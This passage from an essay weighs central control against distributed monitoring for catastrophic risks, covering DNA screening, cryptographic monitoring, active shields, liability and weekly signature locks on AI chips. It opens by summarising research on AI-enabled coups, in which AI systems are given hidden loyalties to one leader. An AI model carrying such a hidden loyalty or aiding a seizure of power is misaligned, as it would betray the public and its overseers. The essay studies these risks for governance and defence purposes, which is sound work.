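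AI could remove that protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer needs their consent. They describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. Organisations could openly build systems that obey one leader. Someone with access to a system's development could give it a hidden loyalty, which might pass to later systems it helps build. Or a few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

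Their remedies include independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules against AI assisting in a coup, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. The last remedy conflicts with proposals to put advanced AI in a single secure project. Such a project might stop terrorists from getting the technology, but it would also give one group the exclusive access that a coup requires.

Foresight Institute also worries about robots that enforce the law. People can refuse an order they consider criminal, and after the Nuremberg trials many came to believe they had a duty to do so. A robot could refuse only if engineers designed it to, and Foresight expects governments to deploy these robots before anyone knows how to design them that way.

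A controller can become oppressive even if it starts out with good intentions. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that an authority must stay in power to prevent disasters, so it has a reason to treat opposition as a threat to humanity. It would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and to develop dangerous weapons for itself. This seems plausible for a government with unlimited powers and an unlimited mandate, but it doesn't describe the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose powers and mandate are limited.

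### The danger of getting there

An attempt to create a single controller could cause a war. Foresight Institute warns that countries with good reasons to resist a world government might attack before one takes over. This danger resembles a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful states have an incentive to strike.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that two countries may fight even when both prefer a bargain to war, because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain after the balance of power shifts.

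Suppose a country would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Fighting now is worth

0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the stake

The country's chance of winning falls to 5 per cent once its rival has built a worldwide enforcement system, and fighting is then worth only 4 per cent. The rival could promise to leave the country more than 40 per cent, but nobody could enforce that promise once the system was running. The country therefore has a reason to attack before then, even if its rival is sincere.

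In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The threat was meant to prevent war. It might have prevented the later arms race, but it might also have led to war.

Control does not always require such a sudden shift. States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty one at a time and kept their armies. A country has much less reason to attack over an agreement that leaves it able to defend itself, and most proposals for screening DNA or tracking chips leave military forces untouched. But a country may still see chip tracking as a threat if its rival makes the chips.

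### Replies from supporters of control

Central control is a matter of degree, so an argument against a world police force may not apply to a DNA screening office. The office might leak its list of dangerous sequences or unfairly block a competitor's research, but it could not imprison a population. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without creating a global state.

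Buterin agrees in *d/acc* that control is a matter of degree, but he thinks even mild forms can do harm, for example when companies and governments resist public scrutiny of biotechnology. He also notes that safety rules usually exempt a government's own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A licence system that exempted military laboratories would not have prevented the accidents at Sverdlovsk or Dugway.

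Supporters also argue that courts, auditors, elections and a free press can keep an authority in check. Dugway is evidence for this, and so is the end of one American surveillance programme. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013. An official oversight board found in 2014 that the records had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation it examined, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The checks worked, but they took more than a decade and depended on a leak that the government treated as a crime.

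The strongest reply is Bostrom's point that a disaster could frighten governments into much harsher measures. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. A disease that killed 100 million would create far greater pressure for emergency powers. Someone who fears a police state therefore has a reason to support modest precautions now that would prevent the disaster, such as DNA screening, but a poor reason to build the institutions of a police state in advance.

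### Comparing the two risks

A simple model makes the choice clearer. Suppose that without control, civilisation has a 1 per cent chance each year of suffering a catastrophe that ends it. The chance of surviving a century is

0.99^100 = 37 per cent

Suppose that control cuts this risk to 0.2 per cent a year, but the controller adds a risk of its own. The result then depends on both risks.

| Arrangement | Total risk a year | Chance of surviving a century |
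|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.0% | 37% |
| Control that adds 0.5% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Control that adds 1% | 1.2% | 30% |

Control helps if it adds less risk than it removes, which here means less than 0.8 percentage points a year. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity. But in the last row, control stops four-fifths of attacks and still leaves civilisation worse off, so proving that it would stop most attacks is not enough to justify it.

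The model treats every failure as final, but a world might recover from a plague that killed a fifth of its people, or from thirty years under a dictator. The next table counts only failures from which civilisation never recovers, using the version of control that adds 0.5 per cent.

| Which failures civilisation can recover from | No control | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50% |
| Half of the catastrophes that control is meant to prevent | 61% | 55% |
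| Half of the controller's own failures | 37% | 64% |

Central control is the worse choice if civilisation can recover from many attacks, despite the permanent loss of life, but can never remove an oppressive world government. If people can correct the authority's mistakes, control is a much better choice. A court that can close a surveillance programme, or an election that can replace its director, may therefore matter as much as reducing the number of attacks.

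The model also assumes that both risks stay constant. Better vaccines and safer software might lower the uncontrolled risk after a few decades. Permanent control would then keep adding risk after most of its benefit had gone. The danger of creating the controller comes at the start. If the transition to the first table's better version of control carried more than about a 26 per cent chance of a civilisation-ending war, that risk alone would cancel the version's entire advantage over the century.

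## Monitoring and control without a single controller

The argument for central control assumes that only a single authority can detect and stop dangerous activity. If several parties could share that power, they could avoid some of the dangers of a world authority. Most proposals for doing this have not been implemented, but one system for screening DNA orders already works.

### Three kinds of monitoring

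Peterson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitoring by who gets to see the information.

| Kind of monitoring | Who sees the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down surveillance | Officials | Officials can abuse it and outsiders can steal it |
| Mutual transparency | Everyone | Nobody has much privacy |
| Automatic monitoring with agreed triggers | Nobody, until something meets a trigger | It is hard to build and hard to check |

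Bostrom's Panopticon is an extreme form of top-down surveillance. The writer David Brin argued for mutual transparency in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected tiny, cheap cameras to make surveillance unavoidable, and thought the best protection was to let the public watch the powerful in return. This sometimes works. When a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, the police first described a "medical incident", but a teenager's phone video showed what had happened.

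Foresight Institute objects that people with equal access to recordings would not have equal power. Analysing the recordings costs money, so rich organisations would learn more from them. Anyone could also use them for blackmail. Mutual transparency also works poorly for biotechnology. Few neighbours could tell a vaccine experiment from a weapons experiment, and a laboratory that published everything it did might publish something dangerous.

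Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper on how offence and defence scale, illustrates automatic monitoring with a bomb-sniffing dog. A guard who searches a bag by hand also sees the owner's letters and medicines. The dog reacts only to explosives, so the guard learns only whether the bag contains any. Garfinkel sees no reason why other security checks must reveal more than whether the threat they look for is present.

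The US National Security Agency had a prototype of this kind called ThinThread. William Binney, then a senior official there, designed it to filter communications and encrypt data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the September 2001 attacks and, according to Peterson and colleagues, eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption.

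ThinThread suggests that engineers could build such limits more than twenty years ago, but it also shows how easily an agency that owns the whole system can remove them. The limits would also have depended on the judges, and Foresight Institute points out that the court overseeing the NSA's requests approved almost all of them.

Privacy also depends on how accurate the trigger is, because encryption protects only the people who don't set it off. Suppose a system monitors a million laboratory workers, ten of whom are planning an attack. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will expose about 1,000 innocent people, who will make up 99 per cent of those flagged.

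### What cryptography can and cannot guarantee

Two cryptographic techniques could help prevent the people who run a monitoring system from learning more than they should.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

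(1/2)^20 = 1 in 1,048,576

The friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. In the same way, a DNA company could prove that it had screened every order without showing anyone the orders.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while keeping the data secret. In January 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. They did not want Danisco, the only company that bought their beet, to see their bids. Three organisations, including Danisco and the farmers' association, jointly calculated the market price from encrypted bids that none of them could read alone.

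If those three organisations had colluded, however, they could have read every bid. Many such systems protect secrets only while enough participants do not collude, so it is important to choose participants with opposing interests, as the Danish farmers did.

Cryptography also cannot verify that a sensor's data is true. It can show that a computer correctly processed the sensor's signal, but not that nobody had covered the sensor or fed it a recording. Engineers call this the oracle problem, and Foresight Institute admits that it is especially serious when some sensor owners are dishonest.

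Foresight Institute also acknowledges the problem of secret leaks. Members of a monitoring network can see and respond when one of them uses force illegally, but they may never notice if it quietly copies private data. Because the system is meant to hide data from observers, it is harder for them to confirm that nobody is misusing the data. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an approved program followed its rules, but not that no second program is running beside it.

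And somebody has to choose the triggers. A government could use a perfectly private system to find people who owned banned books.

### A working system for screening DNA

Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences can conflict with secrecy. The orders may contain customers' trade secrets, and a complete public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free system that a non-profit foundation launched in late 2022, screens orders while keeping both the orders and the list secret.

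The DNA company's computer divides an order into short pieces and disguises them. Several independent servers, each holding only part of a secret key, then scramble the disguised pieces. The company's computer removes the disguise, but the pieces stay scrambled. A database of dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key then checks them for matches.

Ordinary multiplication shows why the disguise does not spoil the comparison. Let a piece of DNA be the number 12 and the disguise be 5. The key is 7, which two servers hold as 3 and 4. The company sends them 12 × 5 = 60. They return 60 × 3 = 180 and 60 × 4 = 240, which add up to 420. The company then divides by its disguise:

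420 ÷ 5 = 84 = 12 × 7

Neither server has had access to the number 12 or the whole key. Anybody could reverse simple multiplication, so the real system uses calculations that are practically impossible to reverse.

SecureDNA screens pieces of DNA as short as 30 base pairs, the units used to measure DNA's length. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it among several screening tools available to companies, including a commercial one that starts at 50 base pairs. The developers tested SecureDNA on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. This shows that the system can handle real orders from several regions, but there appears to be no public figure for its share of the world's orders.

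*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that the servers could not properly confirm who was contacting them, which weakened the protection of the secret list. The analysis did not break the core cryptography, and the developers fixed the flaw in a later version. A mathematical proof covers only the part of a system it describes, so attackers can look for mistakes in the rest.

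Monthly tests give better evidence of how well suppliers screen in general. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes these tests, which the agency began in August 2025 with SecureDNA, IBBIS and MITRE. Suppliers label 1,000 sequences as dangerous or safe, 400 of which count towards their score. In July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences, just above the pass mark of 95 per cent. These suppliers chose to take the test, so others may do worse.

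NIST also sent suppliers twelve orders containing viral sequences, and three went through without further questions. Some suppliers may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so these three orders were not necessarily screening failures. But a supplier that relaxes its checks for trusted customers relies on being able to spot an impostor.

SecureDNA cannot check an order placed with a company that does no screening, or a sequence made on a machine without screening software. According to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without announcing it. SecureDNA's cryptography greatly reduces the fear of exposing trade secrets, which is one reason for refusing to screen, but it is up to customers and governments to get the remaining suppliers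 to take part.

### Active shields that watch one another

Peterson and colleagues and the Foresight Institute want automatic monitoring systems to use force as well as detect threats. Their "multipolar active shield" builds on Drexler's active shield, a proposed network of machines to defend against replicators, but divides the network among many owners.

1. People from rival countries design and simulate the system in public, so that everyone can inspect it before anyone builds it.
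2. Sensors watch places where people could misuse dangerous technology, and encrypt what they record.
3. Software looks for agreed triggers and reveals information only when it finds one.
4. Machines belonging to several parties step in to stop the attack.
5. The parties also monitor one another's machines. If one party breaks the rules, the others combine their forces to stop it.

Foresight Institute also proposes putting a recorder in every automated machine that can kill people and publishing the footage later. It would accept an initial delay of twenty years because it thinks governments might agree to that and shorten it afterwards.

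Something similar to the last step already works on the internet. Many organisations issue the certificates that web browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine, and a false certificate from any of them can deceive people anywhere. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Google engineers then developed public logs of certificates, which anyone can search for false ones. In 2015 the logs helped expose unauthorised certificates that Symantec, a large issuer, had created for Google's sites. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

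This enforcement needed no world regulator, but it worked because a few browser makers could stop trusting Symantec's certificates, so the system was less decentralised than the logs alone suggest. A false certificate also shows up in the logs only after someone has issued it. That delay is tolerable in web security but would not be in a shield against pathogens or replicators.

Foresight Institute compares the shield's rules to a blockchain such as Ethereum, where thousands of computers check one another. A blockchain's rules last only as long as most participants want to keep them. In 2016 a thief took more than $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency from an investment fund, and most of the community agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. A majority of a shield's owners could also agree to something terrible, and the minority would face the majority's combined weapons. If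 every party used the same software, a single flaw might disable the whole shield.

The most serious problem is still the Hobbesian trap that worries Peterson and colleagues, because whoever finishes a shield first could gain an advantage by not waiting for the others. A country that can build a shield with privacy protections and limits on force can also build one without them, much as the NSA replaced ThinThread with a system that lacked its privacy protections. Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It argues that people should still try, because otherwise they will probably get a system with no internal limits. This argument supports designing a shield much more strongly than deploying one.

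### Weekly signatures for AI chips

Buterin's proposal for AI chips is far less ambitious and would involve no force or surveillance. In *d/acc*, he suggests that manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware with a secure component that shuts the hardware down unless it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. If AI began to pose a serious danger, the bodies could withhold their signatures. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

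Because the same signatures would work for every chip, the three bodies could not switch off one country's chips while letting another's run, and governments would find it hard to exempt their own armed forces. Buterin also expects the weekly internet connection to be so annoying that nobody would want to extend the scheme to ordinary laptops.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 5 per cent of weeks, perhaps because of a technical fault or a dispute among its staff. If the chips need all three signatures, they stop in

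1 − 0.95³ = 14 per cent of weeks

which is more than seven weeks a year. If any two signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least two bodies fail:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent of weeks

Requiring all three signatures may also make the system harder to capture, depending on what the captor wants. Suppose each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under hostile control.

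| What the captor wants | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| To keep chips running through a justified pause | 0.1% chance of control | 2.8% |
| To shut chips down without good reason | 27.1% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three signatures protects better against a government or company that wants to ignore a warning, because it would have to capture all three bodies. But any one body could then stop the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, or demand favours for not doing so. The two-signature rule protects equally against both kinds of abuse. Buterin wants to make a pause possible, so his stricter rule makes sense, but companies that lost seven weeks a year would press hard for exemptions.

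Longer-lasting signatures would make accidental stoppages rarer under the stricter rule. If each signature were valid for four weeks and the bodies still signed weekly, an accidental stoppage would require one of them to fail four times in a row. If failures were independent, this would affect only about 0.002 per cent of weeks. However, a deliberate pause could take up to four weeks to begin, which is tolerable for a slow-moving danger but perhaps not for an AI system already attacking computers.

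The scheme would also have to begin long before anyone needed it, because existing chips have no such lock. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, all new chips have the lock and none of the old ones wear out. Unlocked chips would then take log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years to fall to a tenth of the total. A pause before then could not achieve the 90 per cent cut that Buterin wants.

Engineers have built some of the necessary parts. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can provide cryptographic evidence of their identity and software, and in December 2025 the company said it had developed optional software for checking where its chips were. But a lock on a chip has to withstand the chip's owner, who can take the hardware apart. In October 2025, university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat secure areas in Intel and AMD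 processors. The attack also undermined some of the security checks on Nvidia's chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large AI projects, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several methods would help if one failed, but the review found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break them. That still seems broadly true in 2026. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated Buterin's three-signature lock on a leading AI chip.

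Even a working lock would depend on whoever made it. A manufacturer could leave a secret way around it, and a country with its own chip factories could omit it. Splitting control of the signatures among three bodies would still leave a handful of companies in control of the hardware.

### Making people pay for the harm

Legal liability requires no monitoring network, because courts act after harm has occurred. The prospect of being held liable gives people a reason to prevent harm in whatever way is cheapest for them, without a regulator's instructions.

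In *d/acc*, Buterin would place liability first on the users of AI, since they decide what to do with it. Some users could never pay for a large disaster, so he also considers liability for the companies that offer AI services and those that develop the models. His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a hospital or power company a stronger reason to secure its computers.

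American shops provide some evidence that this could work. In October 2015, card networks made shops without working chip readers liable for certain counterfeit-card losses that banks had previously covered. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen by about three-quarters within three years. But criminals moved online, where the chip gave no protection.

For catastrophes, liability is limited by what the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

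0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

but the company can lose only what it has:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $10 million on prevention, a thousandth of what would make sense for society. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers can pay. American law has capped the liability of nuclear power operators since 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, adds that no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

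Liability also does not deter people who intend to destroy everything, including themselves. Aum Shinrikyo's bankrupt estate paid the victims of its attacks only about 40 per cent of what it owed them. Liability is therefore more useful for making careless companies safer than for stopping a group like Aum.

### Scientists who govern themselves

Self-governance works best when the people taking the risk also understand it. Scientists kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium even though, as Sundaram notes, it delayed valuable experiments and no harm had yet occurred. At the Asilomar conference that followed, they agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment and to postpone the riskiest ones. Their recommendations became the basis for regulation in the United States and much of the world.

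About 150 molecular biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but only one bioethicist did, and critics have asked whether the scientists mainly wanted to avoid stricter rules from outside. The agenda also left out biological warfare, so the most famous success of scientific self-governance dealt with accidents and offers little evidence about deliberate attacks.

A later norm failed to stop even a well-known scientist. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. As in the unilateralist's curse, one person's decision was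 enough, even though nearly everyone else in the field had held back.

Self-governance can reach people outside universities too. Sundaram interviewed members of community biology laboratories and found that many of the laboratories had codes of ethics, interviewed applicants and required people to work in pairs or groups. A dangerous project would be harder to hide there than in a private garage. But the rules apply only to people who join, and someone with bad intentions can work alone.

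Ienca and Vayena suggest a public online register for amateur biologists, with fines for unregistered people who have certain equipment. They recognise that this would not eliminate malicious researchers, but it would make them easier to distinguish from harmless hobbyists. It would also be less severe than the German law under which unlicensed genetic engineers face up to three years in prison.

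### Many overlapping authorities

Sundaram thinks scientific and commercial fields differ so much that they need an almost federal system, in which laboratories, professional societies, funders and governments all have a role. One advantage is that a faster body can act while a slower one is still deciding. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how DNA companies adopted a screening framework before the American government finished its first guidance in 2010.

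DNA screening also shows the limits of voluntary cooperation, since some of the companies that would have to comply with mandatory screening signed the open letter asking Congress to require it.

Overlapping authorities can also interfere with one another, as American, Dutch and international bodies did over the H5N1 papers. Having several authorities adds protection only if each makes its own check, because if each assumes that another has already done so, there may be no real check.

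### When one gap is enough

A Type-1 threat is the hardest kind for a distributed system to handle, because a single attacker may need to succeed only once. Having many controllers helps if the attacker has to get past all of them, but not if the attacker can choose among them.

Suppose 20 suppliers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous order. An attacker who can try all of them, without any supplier warning the others, has a good chance of finding one that fails:

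1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent

Now suppose the attacker must get past three independent checks, perhaps by the supplier, the maker of the equipment and the laboratory's own safety staff. If each misses 5 per cent of attacks, the chance of getting past all three is

0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000

Each new supplier weakens the first system, whereas the second gets stronger as checks are added. The second figure is too optimistic because real checks are rarely independent; two screening programs may use the same incomplete list, for example. But it still shows why sharing warnings about refused orders, and checking buyers as well as sellers, could matter more than making any one supplier slightly better.

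A world authority could force every supplier to screen. Governments can achieve some of this by refusing to let their laboratories buy from suppliers that don't. Neither approach would close every gap. Peterson and colleagues point to the illegal drug trade, which has survived decades of policing and could offer a secret weapons laboratory the same hidden channels for money and supplies. That trade also flourishes inside countries with strong central governments, so having a single authority would not guarantee finding every secret laboratory.

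Most laboratories buy DNA from suppliers, so a distributed system can carry out checks there. There would be no similar checkpoint for a weapon made from materials as common as glass and batteries. Any system that reliably stopped such a weapon, whether central or distributed, would need sensors almost everywhere. Foresight Institute concedes that if people could make enough weaponry in a small building, even private homes might not remain private. Homes would still contain sensors even if encryption and rival operators limited who could see the recordings.
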